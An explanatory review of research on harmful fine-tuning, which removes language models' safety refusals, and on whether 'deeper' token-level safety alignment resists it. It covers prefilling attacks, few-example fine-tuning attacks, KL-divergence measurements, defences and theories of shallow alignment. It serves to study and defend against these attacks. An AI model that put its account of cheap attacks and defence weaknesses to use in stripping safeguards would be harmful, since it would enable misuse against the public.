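# Deeper safety alignment as a defence against harmful fine-tuning

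## What harmful fine-tuning undoes and what "deeper" alignment means

Developers usually train a large language model to refuse requests for help with crime, violence and similar harms before they release it. Harmful fine-tuning is further training that removes these refusals. Training on a small set of harmful requests paired with compliant answers often produces a model that complies with almost any kind of harmful request. Researchers have proposed a growing number of defences since 2023. Some are based on the view that ordinary safety training is easy to remove because it changes little beyond the first few words of an answer, or little beyond the model's surface behaviour. If that is right, safety training that goes deeper should be harder to undo.

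### How a model comes to refuse

A language model produces its answer one token at a time, a token being a word or a fragment of a word. At each step the model assigns a probability to every token it knows, given the request and whatever part of the answer already exists. The software picks one token, appends it and runs the model again. The probability of a whole answer is therefore a product. If x is the request and y₁, y₂, y₃ and so on are the tokens of the answer, then

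P(y | x) = P(y₁ | x) × P(y₂ | x, y₁) × P(y₃ | x, y₁, y₂) × …

The model's billions of parameters (also called weights) determine these probabilities. Pretraining sets the parameters by having the model predict the next token across a very large body of text. The result is a base model, which continues text plausibly and has no particular tendency to refuse anything. Safety training then adjusts the same parameters until refusals become the likely response to harmful requests. Developers do this by training the model on written examples of refusals or by rewarding it for answers that human raters prefer. In *Safety Alignment Should Be Made More Than Just a Few Tokens Deep*, Qi, Panda and colleagues (2024) gave 330 harmful instructions to the base and safety-trained versions of Meta's Llama-2-7B. The base model answered 68.6% of them harmfully and the safety-trained model none.

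Fine-tuning repeats the operation with new data. The trainer supplies requests with target answers, and an optimiser changes the parameters in small steps to lower a loss, the sum of −log P(yₜ | x, y₁ … yₜ₋₁) over all the tokens of the target answers. The learning rate sets the size of each step, and an epoch is one pass through the data. The loss has no term for keeping refusals. When the target answers comply with harmful requests, lowering the loss makes compliance more probable, just as training on French answers would make good French more probable.

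### The 2023 finding

Qi, Zeng and colleagues (2023), in *Fine-tuning Aligned Language Models Compromises Safety*, showed how few examples this takes. They fine-tuned OpenAI's GPT-3.5 Turbo and Meta's Llama-2-7b-Chat for five epochs on 10, 50 or 100 harmful requests with compliant answers. They tested the models on 330 other requests, 30 in each of eleven categories that the companies' usage policies prohibit, and had GPT-4 rate every answer from 1 (harmless) to 5. The harmfulness rate is the share of answers rated 5.

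| Model | Before fine-tuning | 10 examples | 50 examples | 100 examples |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5 Turbo | 1.8% | 88.8% | 87.0% | 91.8% |
| Llama-2-7b-Chat | 0.3% | 50.0% | 80.3% | 80.0% |

The ten-example run on GPT-3.5 Turbo cost less than $0.20, and the one on Llama took five parameter updates. The test requests did not overlap with the training examples, so a handful of compliant answers had changed how the models responded to harmful requests in general. The researchers inferred from the speed of the change that safety training makes "relatively surface-level changes". One epoch on Alpaca, a harmless collection of ordinary instructions and answers, also raised the harmfulness rate of GPT-3.5 Turbo from 5.5% to 31.8% and that of Llama from 0.3% to 16.1%.

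Both models are now old, but newer ones have shown the same weakness. In *Learning to Stay Safe*, Goel, Maji and Mazumder (2026) fine-tuned five newer open models of 3 to 8 billion parameters on 300 harmful examples. The attack success rate (ASR), the share of harmful test requests that a model answers harmfully after an attack, rose from between 0.3% and 8.7% to between 96% and 97%. They trained for 20 epochs, so the result shows that harmful fine-tuning can undo the safety of these models, but not how quickly.

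### Who controls the training

GPT-3.5 Turbo and Llama are examples of two settings in which a defender has very different powers. In hosted fine-tuning, which OpenAI offered for GPT-3.5 Turbo, the customer uploads data and the provider trains the model on its own machines without releasing the parameters. In 2023, OpenAI's customers could choose the number of epochs but nothing else about the training procedure. The provider can inspect the data, add its own examples, change the training objective and test the resulting model before giving the customer access.

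These controls help, but none of those that Qi, Zeng and colleagues tried fully prevented the loss of safety. OpenAI's general moderation tool flagged 17 of their 100 harmful requests, and the check OpenAI ran on fine-tuning data at the time flagged none. GPT-4, acting as a judge, flagged all 100. But it passed another set of ten examples that contained nothing openly harmful and taught the model only to obey, and fine-tuning on those ten still raised GPT-3.5 Turbo's harmfulness rate to 87.3%. Adding 100 examples of safe behaviour to the 100 harmful ones cut the rate from 91.8% to 23.0%, still more than ten times the original 1.8%.

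Once a developer releases an open-weight model, anyone can continue training it without supervision. The developer can no longer restrict access (*The Safety Gap Toolkit*, 2025) or filter inputs and outputs, because users run the model themselves. Any protection must therefore be in the parameters at release. *A Few Steps Further* (Zloczower, Lenga and colleagues, 2026) describes this as a structural asymmetry, in which the defender acts once and the attacker then chooses the data, objective, optimiser and length of training. People do use this freedom. *Immunization against harmful fine-tuning attacks* (Rosati and colleagues, 2024) reports that a February 2024 search for "uncensored" on Hugging Face, a public model repository, returned 267 models, though it notes that such models also serve fiction and role-play.

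The survey *Security in the Fine-Tuning Lifecycle of Large Language Models* (Li, Liu et al., 2026) distinguishes four kinds of access. An attacker may plant samples in someone else's training data, have direct access to the weights, distribute a tampered add-on for others to merge into their models, or use a fine-tuning service that accepts only uploads. Direct access and the upload service correspond to the open-weight and hosted settings. The other two usually involve planting hidden triggers in a model for an unsuspecting user, which is a separate problem from openly removing refusals.

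### Depth in tokens

Token depth is how many tokens into an answer safety training still changes what the model is likely to produce. Qi, Panda and colleagues call safety training shallow when its effect is mostly confined to the first few tokens. Part of their evidence is that the KL divergence between a base model and its safety-trained version, which measures how much their next-token probabilities differ, is concentrated at the start of the answer. With deep safety alignment, by contrast, the model can return to a refusal even after an answer has begun harmfully.

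The probability that a model gives a particular harmful answer is the probability of the answer's first token multiplied by the probability of the rest, given that token.

| Case | First token | The rest | Product |
|---|---|---|---|
| Shallow alignment, no attack | 0.001 | 0.9 | 0.0009 |
| Shallow alignment, opening made likely | 0.9 | 0.9 | 0.81 |
| Deep alignment, opening made likely | 0.9 | 0.01 | 0.009 |
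| Deep alignment, both factors raised | 0.9 | 0.5 | 0.45 |

In the first row the model looks safe because it almost never starts a harmful answer, so ordinary testing doesn't reveal that it would nearly always finish one. The second row shows the same model after something has made the harmful opening likely. The model is no longer protected, because all its protection was in the first factor. In the third row safety training also holds the second factor at 0.01, so the product stays below one in a hundred. Qi, Panda and colleagues use the extreme case, in which the first factor is 0 and the second is 1. The overall chance of harm is then zero, but the model is entirely unprotected one token further in.

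The value of the third row depends on what raises the first factor. Prefilling raises it because the user fixes the first tokens of the answer and the model has to continue from them. This leaves the parameters unchanged, so the second factor stays where safety training put it, and a deeply aligned model should resist. Fine-tuning changes the parameters, and its loss covers every token of the target answer, so it raises both factors, which leads to the fourth row. Checking whether a model recovers from a prefilled harmful opening therefore tests its deep alignment but not its resistance to fine-tuning.

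There is still a reason to expect some benefit. In the shallow case, the loss on the harmful answer is −ln 0.001 − ln 0.9, or about 6.9 + 0.1 = 7.0, and nearly all of it comes from one token. In the deep case it is −ln 0.001 − ln 0.01, or about 6.9 + 4.6 = 11.5, so the attacker's training has more to change. Only experiments can show how many more steps that takes, because tokens with a high loss also tend to produce large updates, so a wide gap can close quickly.

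The usual way to deepen alignment is to train on safety recovery examples, in which a refusal follows a harmful opening. Another approach leaves alignment shallow and protects the opening tokens instead. It adds a regulariser (an extra term in the training objective that penalises unwanted change) to the customer's fine-tuning, which keeps the model's predictions for those tokens from shifting far. Only a provider of hosted fine-tuning can impose this.

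### Depth in the network

"Deep" can also refer to layer depth, which is easy to confuse with token depth, a token's position in the answer. To produce each token, the model passes its input through a stack of layers, each of which transforms the output of the one before. The intermediate numbers are the model's activations. Layer depth is a position in this stack, and the whole stack runs for every token.

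Results about depth in layers do not carry over to depth in tokens. Goel and colleagues fitted a linear classifier to a model's activations at the last token of the request, before the model began its answer. The classifier separated harmful from harmless requests with a score above 0.9 in every model family they tried, where 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect. Early layers and the final layers each gave about 0.9 on their own. So a signal that the request is harmful is present through much of the network. That signal may still affect only the first few tokens of the answer, and a model can have it and comply anyway.

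*Immunization against harmful fine-tuning attacks* reviews research on what fine-tuning undoes. Jain and colleagues (2023) found that the effect of fine-tuning lies in a thin wrapper around deeper capabilities, which remain intact. Wei and colleagues (2024) looked for the neurons that contribute specifically to safe behaviour and found that deleting as little as 1% of them fully restored compliance with harmful instructions. Freezing those neurons during fine-tuning did not stop the attack. These findings suggest that harmful fine-tuning teaches a model little that is new and instead restores access to what it learned in pretraining.

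Some defences work on the model's layers, aiming to leave less for an attacker to recover. Representation noising (RepNoise), for example, pushes the model's activations on harmful text towards random noise. A defence can be deep in this sense without training the model to recover from a harmful opening, and vice versa.

### Measuring resistance

Resistance is how much training an attacker needs to make a model harmful while keeping it useful. Researchers measure this training budget in examples, steps, epochs or tokens. Rosati and colleagues (2024) made resistance the first of four conditions a defence must meet before they call a model immunized.

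Resistance to harmful fine-tuning can be strong or weak. Let f(Mₜ) be the harmfulness of model M after t steps of the attack, and φ the highest level the defender will accept. Strong resistance requires f(Mₜ) ≤ φ for every t, however long the attack continues. Weak resistance requires this only up to some number of steps, which the defender tries to make larger than the attacker has the budget to run.

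Their second condition, stability, requires the protected model to perform about as well on harmless tasks as it did before. Generalisation requires the protection to hold against harmful examples the defender never saw, since no defender will have the attacker's data. In the harder version, the attack examples come from a different kind of harm. The last condition, trainability, requires that the model can still learn harmless tasks in roughly the usual number of steps. Rosati and colleagues treat it as optional, but warn that a model nobody can adapt gives well-meaning users a reason to remove the defence.

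To test resistance, researchers run the attack and record harmfulness as the attack budget grows. A single result from one run is weak evidence, because whether a model appears resistant can depend on the learning rate alone. In *Limits of Convergence-Rate Control for Open-Weight Safety*, Rosati, Zeng and colleagues (2026) retrained a RepNoise model on hazardous biology knowledge. It reached 47% accuracy after 510 steps at their lowest learning rate, and 63% after 40 steps at five times that rate. The 2024 framework recommends sweeping the learning rate from a value too low to teach the model anything up to one high enough to ruin it.

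Harmfulness scores also depend on the benchmark's questions. After the same ordinary fine-tuning, the five models in Goel and colleagues' study averaged 0.853 for harmfulness on HarmBench and 0.314 on PROBE-Bench. Scores from different papers are seldom comparable, so it is safest to compare a defended model with an undefended copy of the same model under the same attack.

Evaluations should measure a model's usefulness as well as its harmfulness, because an attacker gains nothing from a broken model. *Immunization against harmful fine-tuning attacks* demonstrates this by protecting Llama-2-7b-Chat with a simple adversarial objective and then attacking it. After 75 steps the model's harmfulness score was 1.22 on the 1-to-5 scale, the same as before the attack, but its sample answers had collapsed into strings of disconnected words, which a judge of harm rates as harmless. Whether this counts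 as success depends on the defender's aim. Some defences try to cause such a collapse, and Zloczower and colleagues accept it as a legitimate strategy, since their attacker wants a model that is both harmful and capable. They record harmfulness and capability together at 21 points during each attack. The collapse is a failure of trainability if harmless fine-tuning also causes it, and in the demonstration the protected model did not learn a harmless task either.

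Most defences delay harmful fine-tuning without preventing it. *Model Immunization Beyond Condition Numbers* (2026) reports this of its own method, and adds that stronger resistance comes with some loss of overall performance. The value of a delay depends on the setting. A provider of hosted fine-tuning can cap the length of a training run, and a delay longer than the cap then works much like a block, provided customers cannot continue the training in another run. Nobody can cap training on published weights. Attacks can also be very cheap. The ten-example attack of 2023 cost under 20 cents, and if the price grows in proportion to the training, a defence that made the attack take a hundred times as much training would have raised its cost to under 20 dollars.

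Rosati, Zeng and colleagues distinguish two uses of slowing down training in open models. In what they call the safety regime, there is no adversary, and slower training helps to prevent accidental misuse. In the security regime, a motivated attacker has some skill and money, but not enough to train a comparable model from scratch. Their own method reshapes the weights so that the optimiser has to take very small steps, and they prove that this slows training when nobody is trying to defeat it. They also prove that, for a broad class of methods that slow the optimiser, including theirs, an attacker who knows enough about the defence can restore fast training with only a linear increase in model size.

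## Token-by-token measurements of what safety training changes

The claim that ordinary safety training is shallow rests mainly on *Safety Alignment Should Be Made More Than Just a Few Tokens Deep*, which Qi and colleagues released as a preprint in 2024 and, with some additions, as a conference paper in 2025. They compared the base and safety-trained versions of two models, Llama-2-7B and Google's Gemma-7B. As in the 2023 fine-tuning study, they tested the models on the 330 requests in the HEx-PHI benchmark and counted an answer as harmful only if GPT-4 rated it 5.

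### How much the first words of a refusal do

Safety-trained models refuse in a very uniform way. On HEx-PHI, Llama-2-7B-Chat began 96.1% of its answers with "I cannot" or "I apologize", and the safety-trained Gemma began 96.7% with "I am unable". To test how much these openings contribute to safety on their own, Qi and colleagues started each base model's answer with a stock refusal and let the model write the rest. The table gives the share of harmful answers.

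| Opening supplied | Llama-2-7B base | Gemma-7B base |
|---|---|---|
| None | 68.6% | 85.4% |
| "I cannot" | 16.4% | 8.7% |
| "I apologize" | 14.4% | 14.1% |
| "I am unable" | 8.1% | 3.9% |
| "I cannot fulfill" | 5.4% | 2.7% |
| "I apologize, but I cannot" | 2.1% | 1.0% |

Without any supplied opening, the safety-trained Llama scored 0% and the safety-trained Gemma 2.1%. A five-word apology brought the base models to roughly the same level. The likely reason is that pretraining text contains many refusals, and people who have just refused something seldom go on to provide it. The more explicit openings worked better, probably because a sentence that begins "I cannot" can more easily end in compliance. The scoring slightly understates the base models' harmfulness, since an answer that drifted from a refusal into partly harmful text, and scored 3 or 4, would count as safe.

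Base models also continue a harmful answer once it has begun. *When Autoregressive Consistency Hurts Safety Alignment* (Lyu, Cai and colleagues, 2026) took 256 harmful requests, each with a written refusal and a written harmful answer, and measured the probability that a base model gave to each successive token of these texts. In both Llama-2-7B and Llama-3.1-8B, this probability rose sharply after the first few positions and settled at a much higher level, for refusals and harmful answers alike. The level was around 0.5, which is high for ordinary prose, where many different words could come next. It is still well short of the near-certainty that the paper's theory assumes, so the paper claims support only for a softer version of the assumption.

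The prefix experiment shows that making a refusal opening likely, while leaving everything after it unchanged, is an easy way to make a model look safe. Finding out whether developers' safety training works this way requires comparing a model before and after that training.

### How far the safety-trained model departs from the base model

At position k of an answer y to a request x, the KL divergence between the safety-trained model and the base model is

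D(k) = Σᵥ P_aligned(v | x, y₁ … yₖ₋₁) × ln [ P_aligned(v | x, y₁ … yₖ₋₁) / P_base(v | x, y₁ … yₖ₋₁) ]

where the sum runs over every token v that the models know. The result is zero if the models agree exactly, and large if the safety-trained model favours tokens that the base model considers unlikely. Suppose only "I" and "Sure" were possible as a first token, and the safety-trained model gave "I" a probability of 0.95 where the base model gave it 0.05. The divergence would be 0.95 × ln 19 − 0.05 × ln 19, or about 2.65. If at some later position the two models gave a token 0.6 and 0.5, with the remainder on a single alternative, it would be about 0.02.

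The comparison requires both models to read the same text. Qi and colleagues built that text by giving the 330 HEx-PHI requests to a copy of GPT-3.5 Turbo whose safety training they had removed, and keeping its harmful answers. They then fed each request and its answer to the two versions of Llama and of Gemma and computed the divergence at every position. The divergence at position k measures how differently the two versions would continue a harmful answer that is already k − 1 tokens long.

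In both families, the divergence was far higher over the first few tokens of a harmful answer than later, when the safety-trained model predicted the next token much as the base model did.

Prefilling tests whether this similarity shows up in behaviour. When Qi and colleagues supplied the first 5 tokens of the harmful answers and let Llama-2-7B-Chat continue, it gave harmful answers to 42.1% of the requests, against none without prefilling. The rate was 51.5% with 10 tokens, 56.1% with 20 and 57.0% with 40. It then levelled off, and was 47.9% with 160 tokens. Even after a long harmful start, the model did not go on to a fully harmful answer in more than four cases in ten. Most of the effect of safety training lies in the first few tokens, but some of it reaches further.

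The curve is hard to interpret because KL divergence doesn't show whether a difference makes a model more or less safe. In the conference version, Qi and colleagues call it "a neutral measure of distributional differences". They were discussing a model they had retrained for deeper alignment, but the point applies equally to the original comparison. A large value at the third token means that the two models' predictions differ there. This difference may be in whether they refuse, or in tone or layout.

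Some of what safety training changes seems to be layout. Bach, Nguyen and colleagues (2025), in *Rethinking Deep Alignment Through The Lens Of Incomplete Learning*, repeated the measurement on Llama 3.1 8B and found the same pattern, with a divergence of about 1.8 at the early tokens that fell to about 0.5. They also listed the tokens that the base model still rates as more probable than the safety-trained model does. Most were punctuation, formatting marks and common words, and few were explicitly harmful. There were more of these tokens after harmful requests than after ordinary ones (45 compared with 30 in the opening positions, and 35 compared with 25 from about the fifteenth position onwards). The counts compare the base version of Llama 3.1 with the safety-trained version of Llama 3, so part of the gap may come from differences between the two releases.

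Developers also train base models to follow instructions, answer in a certain style and greet the user politely, so a comparison of the base and released versions captures the effects of all this training as well as safety training. As Qi and colleagues acknowledge, Lin and colleagues (2024) had already found that the difference between base and released models fades as the text gets longer, on material unrelated to safety. The concentration of changes in the early tokens may therefore be a general feature of how developers turn base models into assistants.

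### Models with other kinds of safety training

Newer training methods can produce a different curve. *ShallowDefend* (2026) studies a model that first writes an assessment of the conversation and then a token that commits it to a decision. This model and an unaligned counterpart both differed sharply from the base model from the first token onwards, as expected, since both assess before they answer. Comparing the two with each other shows the effect of safety training more clearly, because the shared habit of assessing first largely cancels out. The divergence between them was spread over the assessment, peaked near the decision and then faded. The safety-related change therefore still fades once the model has committed itself, but the commitment comes later.

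*SAVeR²* (2026) applies the measure to a model trained to reason about safety before it answers. The divergence from the base model stayed high throughout the answers to safety-related requests and very low on general ones. The low divergence on general requests makes it unlikely that a change of style alone explains the result. Behavioural tests would still be needed to show that the change at later tokens was towards safer answers.

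Shallowness thus depends on how a model was trained, and the direct evidence for it comes from a few fairly small models. Qi and colleagues chose Llama-2 and Gemma because they judged the two models' safety training closest to that of leading commercial systems at the time. Outsiders cannot measure shallowness in a closed model, because doing so requires the token probabilities of both the base and released versions.

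### Six steps of harmful fine-tuning

The same token-by-token approach can track a model during harmful fine-tuning. Qi and colleagues fine-tuned Llama-2-7B-Chat on the 100 harmful examples from the 2023 study by Qi, Zeng and colleagues and tested it every two parameter updates.

| Updates | ASR on HEx-PHI |
|---|---|
| 0 | 1.5% |
| 2 | 22.4% |
| 4 | 76.4% |
| 6 | 87.9% |

Each update used a batch of 64 examples, so after six updates the model had seen each example three or four times. Training for 25 passes through the data gave 88.9%, only one point more, so nearly all of the loss of safety had occurred by the sixth update.

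They recorded three quantities at each token position. One is the loss on the token at that position, averaged over the 100 training examples. Another is the size of the gradient, ‖∇ log P(yₜ | x, y₁ … yₜ₋₁)‖₂. The gradient has one number per parameter, which is the rate at which the token's log-probability changes as that parameter changes. Its size is the square root of the sum of the squares of these numbers, and it indicates how strongly training on that token would change the parameters.

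The last quantity is also a KL divergence, but it measures what the attack changed rather than what the developer's training changed, as the previous experiment's comparison with the base model did. It compares the fine-tuned model with the safety-trained model it started from, on answers that the fine-tuned model wrote to the HEx-PHI requests.

Before the attack, the loss and the gradient were both much larger at the first few tokens than at later ones. After a few updates, the divergence from the original model was also largest at the first few tokens. Loss and gradient both tend to be larger when the model gives the target token a low probability. If that probability is p, the gradient with respect to the raw scores that the model converts into probabilities has a size between 1 − p and √2 × (1 − p). This gradient is therefore about ten times as large for a compliant first word with probability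 0.001 as for a later word with probability 0.9. The full gradient also depends on the rest of the network.

On this account, the early updates mostly make a compliant opening likely. The rest of the harmful answer then needs little further training, because the model's predictions for later tokens had stayed close to the base model's.

The rise in ASR is probably more abrupt than the change inside the model. Qi and colleagues generated answers by top-p sampling with p set to 0.6, which samples only from the most probable tokens, up to a combined probability of 0.6. As long as a refusal opening has a probability above 0.6, a compliant one cannot appear. Once the refusal falls below that level, compliant openings can become frequent within an update or two. The 54-point jump between the second and fourth updates may partly reflect this threshold.

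These measurements show where and when the change happens, but not that deeper alignment would have prevented it. In their 2024 preprint, Qi and colleagues argued that shallow alignment is "likely also an underlying driver" of the weakness to fine-tuning. The conference version drops "likely", though the step-by-step measurements are the same.

The attacked model's protection already lay in its opening tokens, so the attack predictably changed those tokens most. If safety training had also made the later tokens of a harmful answer unlikely, the attack would have had more to change. Measuring how much longer that takes requires attacking a model with deeper alignment. The deeper model that Qi and colleagues trained remained vulnerable to harmful data.

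### Harmless data and the first ten updates

Fine-tuning on ordinary customer data can weaken refusals too, and this loss also comes early. Qi and colleagues fine-tuned Llama-2-7B-Chat on SQL Create Context, in which the model turns questions into database queries, and on Samsum, in which it summarises conversations. After ten updates, the ASR had risen from 1.5% to 13.6% with SQL Create Context and to 22.1% with Samsum. After more than 600 updates, it was 14.9% and 25.5%. The first ten updates account for about 90% of the increase with SQL Create Context and 86% with Samsum.

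The gradients were again much larger at the first few tokens, although nothing in the data was harmful. Qi and colleagues attribute this to another effect of the developer's training, a strong habit of opening ordinary answers with phrases such as "Sure, I'd be happy to help!" The answers in the two datasets start directly with the query or the summary. The model gives such openings a low probability, so the first tokens have a high loss and produce large updates. Qi and colleagues hypothesize that these updates also affect the model's refusals, which depend on the same positions. This differs from the account of harmful fine-tuning, where the data directly train the model to comply.

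Gemma did not show the effect. Full fine-tuning on the same datasets raised its ASR from 1.8% to only 2.0% with the summaries and 2.8% with the database task, though its KL curve was as front-loaded as Llama's. Shallow alignment alone is evidently not enough to make harmless fine-tuning dangerous, although the comparison is confounded because Qi and colleagues trained Gemma with a learning rate a quarter of Llama's.

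The choice of harmless examples also matters. *DataShield* (2026) ranks ordinary examples by how much they are likely to damage safety and fine-tunes a model on the 1,000 lowest-ranked. On HEx-PHI requests, the fine-tuned model's divergence from the original safety-trained model stayed minimal at each token. A low value is more informative than a high one here, because two models that give nearly the same probabilities after the same text will behave in nearly the same way, whatever the direction of any remaining difference.

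However, selecting training examples only partly protects the model. *When Safety Routing Breaks* (2026) sorts harmless examples by gradient conflict, roughly how far the update from an example works against the model's refusals. In one test, training on 100 low-conflict examples instead of high-conflict ones reduced the attack success rate from 83.0% to 54.2%. Even the least conflicting examples left it above 52% in every condition.

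A KL curve can also be misleading as a measure of the damage from fine-tuning. *SafeCOMM* (2025) compares three models fine-tuned on telecommunications data with their base versions, finds a high divergence at the first few tokens that soon falls, and presents this as token-level proof that such data degrade safety. But Llama-2-7B-Chat has a curve of that shape against its base model before any further fine-tuning. Showing degradation requires comparing the fine-tuned model with the safety-trained model it came from, or counting harmful answers.

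Qi and colleagues tested the early-update explanation by repeating the fine-tuning with a warm-up, in which the learning rate starts low and rises over the first ten updates, and leaving everything else unchanged. The figures are averages over three runs, so they differ slightly from those above.

| Training data | ASR, standard fine-tuning | ASR, with warm-up |
|---|---|---|
| Conversation summaries | 23.4% | 3.8% |
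| Database queries | 15.4% | 3.3% |
| 100 harmful examples | 88.9% | 89.4% |

With the harmless data, the warm-up removed most of the safety loss, and the models learned their tasks just as well. This is better evidence than the gradient plots, because the experiment changed the suspected cause and measured the effect. The warm-up made no difference with the harmful examples. They keep training the model to comply after the warm-up ends, so it only delays the same updates.

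## Theory of why safety training stays shallow and why models revert

The token-by-token measurements show that ordinary safety training mostly changes the start of an answer, but they do not explain why, which matters for defence. If later tokens change little only because training neglects them, a developer can correct this, and harmful fine-tuning may then take longer. If models tend to drift back to what they learned in pretraining, extra safety training may be lost as quickly as the original training.

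Researchers have proposed gradient concentration and autoregressive consistency to explain why safety training misses the later tokens, and elasticity to explain why further fine-tuning undoes that training. Each theory comes with experiments, but none of them tests harmful fine-tuning on a model with greater token depth.

### Gradient concentration

Bach and colleagues (2025) argue that the later tokens of an answer receive too little training signal. In all the common methods of safety training, each token contributes its own gradient to the update, and they give two reasons why these contributions should shrink along the answer. A later token depends on a longer context, and they argue that the attention computations over that context dilute its gradient. Early tokens also influence every later prediction, so they affect many terms of the loss, while the last token affects only its own.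 On this account, safety training begins to change the later positions, but the signal becomes too weak to complete the change.

This is an informal argument, and parts of it fit modern language models poorly. These models are transformers, in which every token passes through the same number of layers and attention connects a late token to any earlier one in a single step. The gradient's path does not grow with position, unlike in older recurrent networks. All positions also share the same parameters. Changing the activations at an early token does affect everything after it, but this doesn't show that a parameter update would leave later predictions unchanged.

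Measuring the gradient at each token position during safety training could settle the matter. Bach and colleagues define the size of this gradient but report no measurements of it during safety training. Qi and colleagues plot gradients from harmful fine-tuning of a finished model. In that setting the first tokens are also the least probable, so the plots cannot show whether position or low probability made the gradients large.

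The main experiment tests whether strengthening the later changes restores refusals. While Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct wrote its answer, Bach and colleagues ran the base model alongside it. Wherever the base model gave a token v a higher probability, they lowered the raw score s of that token:

s_new(v) = s_aligned(v) − α × [ s_base(v) − s_aligned(v) ]

where α sets the strength of the penalty. With the first four tokens of a harmful answer prefilled, the attack success rate fell from 47.5% to 0.2%. Scores on eight of nine standard benchmarks moved by at most 1.2 points, and the ninth, ToxiGen, fell by 4.7.

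Safety training had evidently changed the later predictions in a useful direction, but too weakly to affect behaviour. This supports describing the training as incomplete, but it is not evidence that weak gradients were the cause, because the penalty would work equally well if the change were small for some other reason.

Bach and colleagues then built the same correction into the parameters. They trained each model to imitate a teacher whose scores were 1.2 times those of the safety-trained model minus 0.2 times those of the base model. They also added a penalty that lowered the scores of the 100 tokens that the base model favoured most in harmful contexts. They tested the result with prefilling, and separately after fine-tuning on Dolly, a collection of harmless instructions and answers. The table gives the share of harmful answers.

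| Model | Prefilling, original | Prefilling, retrained | After Dolly, original | After Dolly, retrained |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-2-7B-Chat | 23.0% | 0.5% | 21.4% | 4.4% |
| Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct | 90.1% | 14.8% | 25.3% | 12.3% |
| Qwen-2.5-7B-Instruct | 85.9% | 44.3% | 24.7% | 13.8% |
| Qwen-3-8B-Instruct | 96.1% | 16.4% | 10.7% | 4.7% |

Retraining cut the harm after harmless fine-tuning by 44% to 79%. On Llama-2-7B-Chat, however, training on safety recovery examples gave the same 4.4% as retraining. In this test, greater depth seems to help, but targeting the tokens that the base model favours added nothing.

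Those tokens are also a doubtful sign of incomplete learning. Probabilities add up to one, so any training that changes a base model's probabilities must lower them for some tokens, and those are the tokens to which the base model gives a higher probability. The retraining made such tokens more frequent in all four models, which Bach and colleagues present as confirmation that their penalty worked, but their number should have fallen if they marked unfinished safety training.

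### Autoregressive consistency

Lyu and colleagues attribute shallow alignment to autoregressive consistency, a model's tendency to continue an answer the way it began. Formally, for any small number ε, there is a position in the answer after which the base model gives each actual next token a probability above 1 − ε. They assume this holds for both refusals and harmful answers, and derive shallow alignment from it in four steps.

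1. When one token is nearly certain, small changes in the raw scores hardly alter the probabilities. The matrix of derivatives that links probabilities to scores has a size below √(2ε).
2. Suppose that the scores themselves change at a rate of at most C as the parameters change. By the chain rule, the probabilities then change at a rate below C√(2ε).
3. The loss gradient for such a token is therefore smaller than C√(2ε) / (1 − ε), which is close to zero when ε is small. The early tokens, which the model cannot yet predict with confidence, supply nearly all of the update.
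4. After a small update, the late tokens are still nearly certain, with a slightly larger ε. The same reasoning covers the next update, and so on to the end of training.

The bound also covers the late tokens of harmful answers, so training on refusals barely changes how the model would continue one. This holds for both supervised training on written refusals and direct preference optimisation (DPO), which trains a model to favour one answer over another.

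The theorem gives no useful limit at the probability of about 0.5 that Lyu and colleagues measured for later tokens. There, ε is about 0.5 and √(2ε) is about 1, but the matrix in the first step is smaller than 1 for any set of probabilities. A rough calculation suggests that the gradient with respect to the raw scores can be at most about three times as large at an early token as at an average late one. With an average probability of 0.5, this gradient averages at least 0.5 at late positions, and it can never exceed about 1.4 at any position. A refusal also has many more late tokens than early ones. The rest of the network could make the difference larger, but the theorem does not show that it does.

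The theorem also covers only limited safety training. The highest learning rate it allows is inversely proportional to the number of updates, so the parameters can move at most a fixed total distance, however long training lasts. Lyu and colleagues assume, rather than prove, that training changes the early tokens.

Their experiments directly test models' tendency to continue the text so far. They placed a short harmful passage partway through a refusal and let the model continue. Llama-2-7B-Chat and Gemma-2-9b-it failed to return to a refusal in more than 75% of cases. A model can therefore refuse for many tokens and still switch to harmful content. Lyu and colleagues gave copies of Llama-2-7B-Chat three kinds of extra safety training and tested them with 50-token harmful passages.

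| Extra safety training | ASR, passage at the start | ASR, passage inside a refusal |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary refusals | 80.4% | 80.4% |
| Recovery from a harmful opening | 9.0% | 22.3% |
| Recovery from a harmful passage inside a refusal | 11.0% | 3.4% |

In the last condition, the training procedure tried 32 random positions for the passage and used the one where the model was most likely to continue harmfully. Training on harmful openings carried over only partly to passages elsewhere, so Lyu and colleagues call greater depth "helpful but incomplete". The attack success rates are probably too high, because an attack counted as successful if none of a list of refusal phrases appeared in the next 50 tokens, even if the continuation was harmless or incoherent. The comparison between rows is more reliable, though the test favours models trained to produce those phrases.

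These results support the behavioural claim that models continue what they have begun, but they do not test the explanation of why safety training missed the later tokens, since Lyu and colleagues did not measure gradients during training.

### Elasticity

Ji, Wang and colleagues (2024), in *Language Models Resist Alignment*, argue that models have a general tendency, which they call elasticity, to return to the distribution they learned in pretraining. The paper won a best paper award at the 2025 meeting of the Association for Computational Linguistics.

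Ji and colleagues treat a language model as a compressor. An encoder can store a token of probability p in about −log₂ p bits, so a model that predicts a text well can store it compactly. The length of a dataset's code therefore measures how well the model fits that dataset. They consider a large dataset D₁ for pretraining, a much smaller D₂ for alignment and a still smaller D₃ for later fine-tuning, and derive how the fit to D₁ and D₂ changes as D₃ grows.

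The derivation makes strong assumptions: the model fits the three datasets pooled together, each weighted by its size; the datasets are unrelated; and their probabilities follow the same heavy-tailed (Pareto) distribution. Because the pooled predictions are a weighted average, the largest dataset influences them most, and adding a new dataset changes its fit least. If the pretraining data D₁ is k times as large as the alignment data D₂, the fit to D₂ changes about k times as fast as the fit to D₁, up to a constant factor. With a pretraining corpus 100,000 times the size of the alignment data, the fit to the alignment data would change about 100,000 times as fast.

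Ji and colleagues compare this to two springs joined end to end. The same force stretches both, and the stiffer one stretches less. Dataset size corresponds to stiffness, and the change in KL divergence from a dataset corresponds to the stretch.

Several features of the theorem limit what it implies about harmful fine-tuning:

- Real training is sequential. During an attack the model sees only the attacker's data, while in the theorem the pretraining data are still part of the mixture.
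- Harmful examples directly contradict the safety data, whereas D₃ is unrelated to both of the other datasets.
- The paper is inconsistent about the direction of the change. Its formula makes a higher value mean better compression, but the accompanying text treats a higher value as worse. The proof uses the formula, and so, read literally, has the fit to both datasets improving as D₃ grows.

The ratio between the two rates doesn't depend on the sign, but the claim that alignment deteriorates has to come from the experiments.

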